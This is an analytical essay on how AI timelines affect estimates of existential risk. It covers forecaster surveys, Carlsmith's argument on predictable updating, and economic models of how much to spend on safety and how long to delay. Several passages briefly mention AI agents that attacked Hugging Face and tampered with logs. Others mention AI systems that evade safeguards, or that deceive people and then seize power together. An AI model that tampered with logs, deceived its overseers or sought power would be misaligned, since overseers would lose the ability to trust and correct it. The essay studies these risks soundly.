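Early arrival can be a sign of danger without causing it. If AI is easy to improve, it will probably arrive soon and then advance very fast. A law that delayed its arrival would not make it harder to improve. The reader's table uses the risk in worlds where AI arrives early, for whatever reason. That risk alone doesn't show what a delay would change, which someone deciding whether to support a slowdown needs to know.

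### Why an early arrival could be more dangerous

The most obvious reason to raise the estimate is that people would have had less time to learn how to make AI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rough estimate of 50% for the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe, and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, the risk would take about 50 years to fall almost to zero. Progress might slow as researchers used up the easier ideas. It might also speed up as more people joined the field and as researchers became surer that they were experimenting on the kind of system that would matter.

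The illustrative reader starts from a lower risk, 15%, but can assume that it also falls to zero in a straight line over 50 years. It would then fall by 0.3 percentage points a year and reach 8% after about 23 years. The reader's two figures are therefore consistent with this rate of progress if a typical later arrival comes about 23 years after an early one. Nobody has measured the true rate, so this only checks that the gap between the figures isn't absurd.

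Governments would be less prepared too. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, a 50% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2034. Those who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had already voluntarily held back its Mythos model, and that the EU would gain new powers in August. Others thought voluntary restraint would make state action unnecessary, or that governments would regulate the use of AI rather than its release. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as a restriction on initial release because the models were already out, but it shows that a government can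 act against a particular model.

A serious accident might change governments' minds, but it might not happen in time. The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which makes the chance of one by then about 16%. On these numbers, transformative AI that arrived within three years would probably come before any accident of that size. But faster progress would also make accidents more likely, so the chance of a warning is probably somewhat higher than 16% if transformative AI is that close.

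AI that arrives early may also improve faster. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note comparing full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045, explains why. AI can improve AI through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories. The software route is the fastest and probably the first that AI could pursue without people, so an early intelligence explosion would depend mainly on software. A later, slower explosion would give AI systems that are roughly as capable as humans and still under control more time to work on safety.

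The argument from racing has less evidence. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave competition between companies and states a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, according to Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?*. A developer that slows down for safety bears the disadvantage immediately, while everyone shares the benefits. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) adds that reasonable, cost-effective measures would cut the number of risks above 10% from 18 to five. An early arrival would leave less time to adopt them. But the experts' threshold for catastrophe was low, and they looked no further than 2030, so their answers can't show that racing would be milder in 2040. The better argument is that if advanced AI arrives within three years, probably nobody will have slowed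 down.

### Why it could be less dangerous

According to Forethought, the most convincing reply is that present AI systems may be unusually safe. Developers first train them on huge amounts of human writing, which teaches them a great deal about what people value, and later training can build on this. A system trained from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft would be much harder to teach human values. If transformative AI arrives within three years, it will probably descend from today's language models, and today's safety research will apply to it. If it arrives in twenty years, it might work differently, and much of that research might be useless.

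The behaviour of current models supports this only in part. GPT-4o, which learned from human writing, recognised that it should not infect people to speed up cancer research, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned from human writing too. If Christiano is right that rewards for high scores teach systems to pursue scores for their own sake, the advantage of learning from human writing will shrink as developers rely more on such rewards. AI systems might also invent a new kind of system within months of taking over AI research, in which case familiar technology would be present only at the start of an early arrival.

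Fewer developers might also be involved. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, one of the leading American companies very probably develops advanced AI first. By 2035 China has a substantial chance of leading, and by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. A handful of companies under one government should find it easier to agree on precautions than dozens of companies under several, but they could also more easily take power for themselves.

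Two Forethought contributors, Mia and Will, separately estimated the chance that fewer than 20 people will control almost all the world's resources within about a century, assuming no AI takeover.

| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Mia | Will |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 24% | 20% |
| 2035 | 20% | 14% |
| 2045 | 25% | 20% |

Mia puts the risk for arrival in 2027 at 23.7%. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a lead nobody can resist, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does, and China a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power if it does. By 2045 she expects the American coup risk to have fallen to 7%, because slower progress would give people time to prepare, but she also puts the chance of a decisive Chinese lead at 50%. The risk is lowest for arrival between those dates. Both contributors say that their numbers are guesses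 and that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. There is therefore little reason to assign early arrival a higher risk of catastrophe through permanent dictatorship than arrival in 2045.

If advanced AI arrives early, there might also be less unused computing power available to it. If the world's stock of suitable chips doubled every year while research on AI software stopped for three years, a developer who then resumed could put eight times as much computing power into the next system. That might cause the kind of jump in capability that makes safety methods fail. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts such a surplus among the dangers of delay.

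This argument applies to a delay in which chips pile up unused. If AI arrives late because progress is slow despite constant effort, developers will have been using the chips all along. Early arrival also does not remove the danger if companies can still add a lot of computing power by spending more. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expects the world to run short of computing power around 2028. If he is right, an AI system that arrived about then would have little spare capacity to expand into, which would slow an intelligence explosion. A shortage would also make early arrival less likely.

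Delay would also leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove. Most of these dangers add little risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Ord's figure of one in 1,000 per century for existential catastrophe from nuclear war, so each year of delay adds about 0.001 percentage points. New technologies such as engineered organisms are more worrying. But none of these risks belong in the reader's table, which covers only the AI transition.

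The arguments that early arrival makes AI takeover more likely seem stronger to me than the replies. Those arguments apply to almost any kind of AI, while the main reply holds only if present training methods work well and stay in use.

 Forethought likewise thinks it quite likely that the risk of takeover is lower if AI arrives later.

### What forecasters expect from faster progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* is the most direct attempt to measure how much the danger would grow if AI progressed faster. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, along with members of the public, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. It defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period.

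Respondents gave separate estimates for different speeds of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the estimates the experts made without assuming a particular speed. The superforecasters' figures come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

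| Median chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption about speed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption about speed | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

For 2100, the estimates that assume rapid progress are roughly five times those that assume slow progress and about double those that assume no particular speed. The institute reports the first comparison, and Insider.gr reports the second.

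Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. According to Insider.gr, the routes to deaths on this scale that they mentioned included engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI helped escalate, and AI turning against humanity. One of the more optimistic respondents thought such deaths would most probably involve human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. The panelists disagreed about how likely smaller disasters were to lead to protective rules in time.

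The experts' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 10% with no assumption about speed and 15% with rapid progress. That rise is about as large as the rise in the AI figure. Medians can't strictly be subtracted, but there is no sign here that the experts expect advanced AI to prevent many other disasters. The median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI with rapid progress, compared with roughly 30% with slow progress. Those who attributed a large share to AI thought it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, while others saw wars and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right.

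Experts also expected smaller harms to be worse if progress is rapid. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $70 billion under rapid progress and $46 billion under slow progress. Experts also saw a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid. Without that assumption, they expected little change. This is some evidence that faster progress makes a permanent dictatorship more likely, though an authoritarian government need not be permanent.

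The institute's automated forecasts also show higher risk if AI advances faster. Four leading AI models gave a median probability of 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. When each model assumed that, six months later, AI would score higher on a general index of capability than it had thought most likely, its estimate rose by a factor of 1.42. The assumed advance was much smaller than the gap between the panel's slow and rapid scenarios, so one would expect a smaller increase.

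### Applying the panel's figures to the reader's estimate

Part of the fivefold increase comes from whether transformative AI arrives at all, because the slow scenario includes futures in which it never does. The increase therefore does not mean that early arrival is five times as dangerous as later arrival. The comparable figures in the reader's table are 15% for early arrival and 6% for everything else, a ratio of 2.5. A reader who wanted a ratio of five and the same starting total of 7.8% would need 21.7% and 4.3%, and the warning would then raise the total to 11.8%. Even that probably overstates the effect, because "everything else" includes moderate progress as well as slow.

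The panel's catastrophe also differs from an existential one, since humanity could recover from it. The *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction, a hundred times less.

The reader can make a rough conversion with the assumptions used earlier for a later arrival, in which a third of civilisation-scale disasters were permanent and another 3% of futures ended in gradual disempowerment. Applied to the panel's 10% for rapid progress, they give

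10% × 1/3 + 3% = 6.3%

This is less than half of the reader's 15%. It depends heavily on the reader's own assumptions, which supply almost half of it, and on the panel's figures. Nobody can fully test those figures, because only one speed of progress will happen and the forecasts for the others can never be scored. Narayanan advises the panel and values its work, but in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* he and Kapoor stand by their objection to estimates of existential risk.

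A reader who gave the converted figure a third of the weight would lower the conditional risk for early arrival from 15% to about 12%. The warning would then raise the total from 7.2% to 8.6%, rather than from 7.8% to 9.9%. The illustrative reader keeps 15% for now, so that the entire rise to 9.9% comes from the news about timing.

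## Checking whether the change should have been made earlier

The illustrative reader's estimate rose from 7.8% to 9.9% because of a warning the reader could not have counted on. People often become more worried without such a surprise. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith describes a pattern he had seen in others and in himself. A company releases a better AI model, people try it, and many who had been calm about existential risk become much more worried. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected, but if they had expected a model that good, they should have been about as worried before its release.

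### What later credences imply about the present one

A predictable update is a change of credence that a person could have foreseen and so should partly have made already. A person's current credence should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives a catastrophe a 5% chance, but also sees a 50% chance that next year's evidence will raise this to 20%. That possibility alone contributes 10% to the average, so 5% is too low even if their credence would fall to zero in every other case.

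The rule limits how much a person can expect a credence to rise. Let c be the present credence and q the chance that it ever reaches x times c. Suppose the person stops gathering evidence as soon as it does. Since no credence can be negative, the average of the later credences is at least q × xc, so

c ≥ q × xc

q ≤ 1/x

The chance that a credence will ever double should therefore be at most 50%, and the chance of a tenfold rise at most 10%. Carlsmith applies this limit to Thorstad's figure of one in five million for the risk. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a one in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous, and he doubts that anyone is in a position to estimate the risk at all. The limit is just as strict for pessimists, since someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that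 their credence will ever fall to 99%.

The check also applies to people who are waiting for a signal. Carlsmith imagines someone who puts the risk below one in 1,000 because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for it. If there is a 10% chance that a journal will publish it, and publication would raise the person's estimate above 1%, the estimate should already be above one in 1,000.

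### Changes whose direction is foreseeable

A person can reasonably foresee the direction of a change in their confidence, though some people conclude that this should never be possible. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, can be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The 1% chance of falling from 99% to zero balances the 99% chance of rising one point.

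Carlsmith credits Grace with a more useful example. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles down the river. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. If there is one, it will probably be small, and the chance of dying is 10%. The risk of death is now 80% × 10%, or 8%. There is an 80% chance that the sign will be missing and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign will be there and the risk will fall to zero. The person can therefore predict that they will probably become more worried about dying, even though they will probably survive, but the increase would be only two percentage points. Someone who saw no sign and jumped to 50% would need a reason to think that this waterfall was unusually dangerous.

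The illustrative reader started in almost the same position, with an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives this century and a risk of just under 10% if it does. As it becomes clear that the technology is coming, the reader can expect the total risk to rise from 7.8% to just under 10%.

People can foresee a rise of this kind only if they learn that there is a waterfall before they learn how big it is. Otherwise, Carlsmith thinks, people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already believe, so someone who considers catastrophe unlikely should expect to become calmer. In 2023 he listed what a sceptic might expect, including a slump in AI progress, better ways to understand what happens inside models, and no signs of deception. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents tampered with logs, which gave a sceptic who had expected no deception good reason to raise their estimate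 of the risk.

People who already believe the risk is high have to follow the same rule. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worried person in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical arguments for comfort. If finding deception in AI systems would raise someone's estimate of the risk, a thorough search that finds none has to lower it.

### GPT-6 as people imagined it and as it arrived

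When Carlsmith wrote the essay, GPT-6 was an imaginary future model. He supposed that someone sees an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. The overall risk is then

80% × 50% + 20% × 10% = 42%

A second person thinks about GPT-6 only in the abstract and puts the risk at 20% if it is scary smart, which gives

80% × 20% + 20% × 10% = 18%

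If the second person would in fact think 50% on meeting such a model, their estimates are inconsistent, and someone could exploit this with a bet. Suppose they agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. At 20% the ticket is worth $20, so the deal looks good. By the time the sale goes ahead, they think the ticket is worth $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting the winnings.)

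Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in his own step-by-step report. His original 5% estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if the relevant systems became possible. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he faced machines that outdid people in science, strategy and persuasion.

Carlsmith attributes the gap to the difference between explicit belief and gut feeling. A young soldier may expect the trenches to be terrible and still be shocked by them, because he had never really pictured them. Carlsmith had a similar reaction in April 2023 to a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. The paper made him feel that he might be living in a simulation. Yet a year earlier he would have been very confident that he would one day see such an experiment, so it should hardly have affected him.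 Because of cases like this, he now gives less weight to his gut feeling that AI is not very dangerous.

OpenAI released the real GPT-6, called GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. By November, OpenAI had rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as High for AI self-improvement and Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). Anyone who considers these models scary smart can compare their current worry with what they believed in 2023. The table assumes everyone put the risk at 10% if GPT-6 turned out not to be scary smart.

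| Chance in 2023 that GPT-6 would be scary smart | Risk if it was | Total risk in 2023 | Total risk after its release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 42% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 5% | 50% | 12% | 50% |

The person in the last row can reasonably become about four times as worried, because GPT-6 greatly surprised them. The person in the middle row was less surprised, so if they have jumped from 18% to 50%, either they have learned something else or they misjudged in 2023 how dangerous such a model would be.

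In 2023 it was easier to foresee that models would improve than how fast. Researchers had already published scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalls that internal results in mid-2023 persuaded him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetime. Outsiders did not have those results, and even this prediction allowed for a date much later than 2026. A reader in 2023 should therefore have concluded that much better models were likely and decided then how dangerous they would be, while remaining very uncertain about when they would arrive. Someone who became more worried in 2026 had a good reason if it was because the models had come early, but not if it was only because they had finally tried one.

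During the public alarm of September 2026, Coxon's resignation post had more than 110 million views, according to Axios, and millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. This was new evidence for them, but not for anyone who had followed the debate, because Hinton, Musk and others had been giving similar odds for years.

### Checking the reader's change

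To check the rise from 7.8% to 9.9%, the reader can ask what would have happened without the warning. Suppose they had given such a warning a 60% chance if arrival was near and a 20% chance if it was not, which matches the likelihood ratio of 3 used earlier. The overall chance of a warning was then 28% (20% × 60% + 80% × 20%). Without one, the reader's credence in early arrival would have fallen to 11%, and the total risk to 7.0%. The average of the two outcomes is the original estimate:

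28% × 9.9% + 72% × 7.0% = 7.8%

The reader therefore had no reason to make the change earlier. But this also means they should have become slightly calmer if the warning had not come.

A rise to 50% would be much harder to justify. It is a 6.4-fold increase, so the reader should have given it at most a 16% chance beforehand. News about timing alone could not justify it, since even certainty of early arrival would raise the total only to 15%. Going from 15% to 50% would require evidence about danger with a likelihood ratio of about 5.7. Such evidence might come from AI systems that kept evading the best available safeguards, even after developers had fixed every known fault.

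Suppose the reader has no such evidence but suspects that the risk would feel like 50% if AI were about to arrive. If they think that feeling would be accurate, they should have used 50% as the conditional risk for early arrival from the start, which would have made the original total 14.8% (20% × 50% + 60% × 8%). If they think it would be panic, they should keep the conditional risk at 15% and discount the fear if they come to feel it.

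By the same rule, the rise in Christiano's estimate from 4% in September to about 10% in November should have had at most a 40% chance beforehand. This assumes that the loss of control in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* is the same event as the takeover that Constantin reports, and it ignores that the second figure covers a year ending two months later. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Christiano also gave a figure of about 20% in November, but for AI disrupting normal life within a year. Comparing that 20% with the 4% would greatly overstate how much his view changed.

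### When a frightened later self deserves trust

Imagining a later reaction is useful only if the later self will be a better judge. People with a fear of flying may know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to raise their estimate today. Carlsmith accepts that deciding when to trust the later self takes judgement, but he generally trusts his later self about AI because that self will have seen more. He argues that a soldier on the ground understands what a casualty means better than a journalist who may have the correct number.

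The comparison with the soldier gives Carlsmith's argument less support than it needs. The soldier understands better how bad each death is, but the journalist may be better at estimating how many people will die, and estimating existential risk is more like the journalist's task. Using a very capable model can teach someone what it can do, but the shock of using it is not evidence about whether safeguards will work.

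Carlsmith adds that anyone who trusts a more frightened later self must also trust a calmer one. An AI ability that people dreaded sometimes alarms them less once it arrives, and they may be right, as when computers beat people at chess without becoming dangerous. But people also get used to things quickly, and an AI that sounded terrifying in the abstract can seem harmless just because the rest of daily life hasn't changed. One safeguard against both errors is to write down in advance which observations would change the estimate, and by how much.

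### Credences that swing or keep rising

Carlsmith admits that his worry varies from day to day. Sometimes he cannot see how things could go well, and sometimes the story of AI systems deceiving everyone and then seizing power together seems too specific to be likely. The averaging rule allows some variation but makes repeated swings improbable. Someone at 5% should see at most a 50% chance of rising to 10%, and from there at most a 95% chance of falling back to 5%, which leaves at most about a 2% chance of making that round trip five times.

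Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that the part they remember varies from day to day. If so, swings in their estimates come from what they happen to remember rather than from new information, and averaging several days' estimates would be better than relying on the latest.

Frequent small changes are less suspicious. Thomas Kwa argues in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that people who follow AI closely should often find their estimates moving by a percentage point in a week. If an estimate starts at c and moves up or down by a fixed step s until it reaches zero or 100%, the expected number of steps is

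c(1 − c) / s²

With one-point steps, this gives 2,500 steps starting from 50% and about 720 starting from the reader's original 7.8%. Over ten years, 720 steps would be more than one a week.

The result depends on how evidence arrives. An estimate of 50% would need only 25 steps if each were ten points. Another participant in the discussion of the post pointed out that someone might expect no clues until either a catastrophe happened or ten years passed safely. That person's 50% would fall by only about 0.1 points in a typical week. Kwa and his critic agreed that sensible people usually get some evidence along the way. They also agreed that superforecasters make many small changes, and that rounding these into fewer, larger ones makes their near-term forecasts less accurate. But both advised against trying to change an estimate every week, because it encourages people to fixate on individual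 news stories.

Carlsmith warns against mechanically applying the advice to "just update all the way", which people sometimes give to someone whose estimate has risen steadily for years. If improving polls have made someone 95% sure that a candidate will win, they should not go to 100% just to avoid another predictable rise.

*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* explains how a steady rise in estimated risk can be reasonable. Its example assumes that either somebody solves alignment or AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of a solution, which is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years. The first year has a 91% chance of passing without a solution, which would raise the risk to 11%. The risk would be 18% after five years without a solution and 53% after nine. A solution at any point would reduce it to zero. The chance of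 ever reaching 53% is only 19%, the maximum under the 1/x limit.

Sometimes a person should change their mind all at once. If someone's whole case for safety is that AI cannot do a particular thing, they should abandon that case as soon as AI does it. A commenter on the post also points out that a steadily rising estimate may already be too high because the person making it has counted the same evidence more than once. Extending the trend would then make the error worse.

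### When to drop the earlier estimate

Someone who breaks the 1/x limit has probably made a mistake, but it could be in either the old estimate or the new one. Carlsmith illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. Someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. Under the limit, that change should have had less than a one-in-a-billion chance. The person made it without any astonishing new evidence, because the first number was a careless answer to a silly question and didn't reflect any expectations about their later credences.

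Estimates of AI risk deserve more thought than that, but many have the same weakness. Carlsmith therefore advises someone who once put the risk at 0.00002%, and now thinks 20% is right, not to choose a lower figure just to look consistent. He is willing to apply this advice to his own estimate of 5%, which he soon more than doubled. He says that new evidence may have justified the change, or he may simply have been wrong.

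The old estimate may reflect information its owner has forgotten. Before replacing 7.8% with 50%, the illustrative reader should revisit the reasons for the 15% and 8% conditional risks. If those reasons still seem sound, the reader should be suspicious of the new fear. If the figures turn out to be guesses the reader can no longer defend, the reader shouldn't keep them just because they made a jump to 50% look improbable.

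## How much the risk should count for people alive now

Christiano's warning raised the illustrative reader's estimate of existential risk this century from 7.8% to 9.9%. How much people should give up to lower that risk is a separate question. The interests of people already alive can justify giving up a great deal by themselves, although philosophers often appeal to the vast number of people who might live in the future.

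### The price of a small risk of death

To decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost, many governments use the value of a statistical life, which is what a group of people would together pay for a measure expected to save one of them. American agencies use a figure of about $10 million. Cutting each person's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would save one life on average among 1,000 people, so it would be worth $10 million to them together, or $10,000 each. For 340 million Americans, the same cut would be worth $3.4 trillion, about a tenth of what the US economy produces in a year.

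In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this kind of reasoning to conclude that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They also think such analysis is a better guide for a democracy than arguments from the far future, which would justify reducing existential risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation.

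The method works best for small risks. Multiplying $10 million by a 1% risk gives $100,000, which is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000. People could pay that over many years, but each extra dollar would be harder to give up, so they would pay less than ten times as much for a risk reduction ten times as large. Someone asked to accept a large risk might refuse any amount of money.

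The method also assumes that most people survive. When a road accident kills someone, others raise the children and finish the work, and the victim's savings go to the heirs. If everyone died at once, none of this would happen and unspent money would be worthless. Adding up individual deaths therefore probably understates the loss, even before counting future generations. The method also places no value on avoiding a permanent dictatorship that leaves people alive. If extinction makes up a third of existential catastrophes, as the reader assumed earlier, the method covers only 3.3 of the reader's 9.9 percentage points.

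### How much to spend on safety

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turns the value of life into a budget. His model takes it for granted that advanced AI will arrive and puts no value on future generations. If people spend a share s of national output on safety every year for T years, the remaining risk of extinction is

Risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(sT)

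Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that spending a full year's output would remove. In the main case, δ₀ is 1%, the risk comes after ten years, and φ and ξ are both one half.

| Assumption | Recommended spending, share of output each year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
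| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| The risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. Optimal spending on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of output a year, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. For the United States, 1% would be more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. In a third of the simulations, optimal spending was zero because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. It would also be zero in the main case if the risk were only 0.1%.

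The recommended spending looks too high for the value of life it is based on. In the main case, spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model compares the value of people's remaining lives with the cost of one year's spending, although the spending continues for ten. If it counted all ten years, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the recommended spending in the main case would be zero.

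That result depends on the guess that spending a year's output would eliminate only half of the removable risk. Nobody has measured this, and the first few billion dollars would presumably go to the most promising work. A simpler test is how much a budget would have to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, which is worthwhile if it cuts each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk of extinction is 1%, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it. The reader's near risk of 6.4% includes about 2.1 points of extinction risk, and removing 4% of that extinction risk would be enough. Jones's broader claim, that a risk of about 1% can justify large spending without counting future generations, therefore holds if safety work is at least this effective.

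### How much risk faster growth could justify

The spending model leaves out what people would gain from AI, which Jones had considered in an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the example that Stanford Graduate School of Business summarises, AI makes the economy grow extremely fast, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of ending the world, and people have to decide when to stop using it.

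As a simplified example, suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year, and people keep their gains after they stop using it. Another year of using AI then makes everyone 10% richer for good but carries a 1% chance of losing everything. This is worth it if people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. Suppose the ratio is now six. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them.

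| Satisfaction from consuming an amount c | When people should stop | How much richer they are by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant plus ln c | After 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| A constant minus 1/c | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |

In the first row, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, however rich people already are. In the second, satisfaction approaches a ceiling as income rises. Jones likewise finds that people in the first case would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for large enough gains, while people in the second are far more cautious. Because their satisfaction has a ceiling, even a huge increase in wealth would not persuade them to take a large risk.

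The prospect of longer life can persuade people alive now to accept the risk. If AI also cured diseases, people would be risking years of life to gain more, and Jones found that relatively large risks could then be worth taking. But Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) allows the economy to keep growing without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks because people give up less by waiting.

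### Lives lost to delay

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people already alive, who can expect to live about 40 more years. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live another 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit would be 33%.

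Those limits assume that the only alternative is never to build it. If people can wait while researchers make it safer, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table shows the best delay when safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

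| What people care about | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounting, and life after the launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| The same, but each extra year of life matters less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The delays are fairly short because the model attaches a high death toll to waiting. It uses a 2.5% annual chance of death for everyone, to match an average of 40 more years of life, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of eight billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Most people are young and will die much later, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies.

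The choice of death rate makes a large difference to the illustrative reader, who puts the risk from early arrival at 15%. Suppose every catastrophe would kill everyone. At Bostrom's yearly death rate of 2.5%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 2.1 percentage points. At the actual rate of 0.8%, a fall of about 0.6 points is enough. If safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, it would be best to launch at once under Bostrom's rate and to wait about eight years under the actual rate. The reader earlier assumed a fall of only 0.3 points a year, which is too slow to justify waiting at either rate. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on whether people would use the time well.

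Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because they could then test the system itself. He suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for somewhere between a few months and a few years. He warns that if a pause came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again. A pause might also move the work to less careful countries or to the military. A leading developer would avoid many of these problems if it used its head start for extra precautions, because its pause would end when a rival caught up.

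The best date also differs between people. Someone who is old or seriously ill might die during a delay that would matter little to a healthy 20-year-old. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish actors should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. For example, a technique that halved the risk might persuade someone to launch a system that they had considered too dangerous.

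In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Unlike a patient offered surgery, nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. In a reply to similar criticism, posted below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that a patient can still benefit from seeing the trade-offs worked out, and that he would not endorse this way of valuing outcomes as the whole truth. Haggstrom's objection is strong against anyone who would launch because of the calculation alone. But delay also affects people who have not agreed to it, including those who would die before a cure arrived.

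### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

Some critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing or soon will, such as lost jobs and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the simplest form of this claim, which is about public attention, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with about 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more than catastrophe did.

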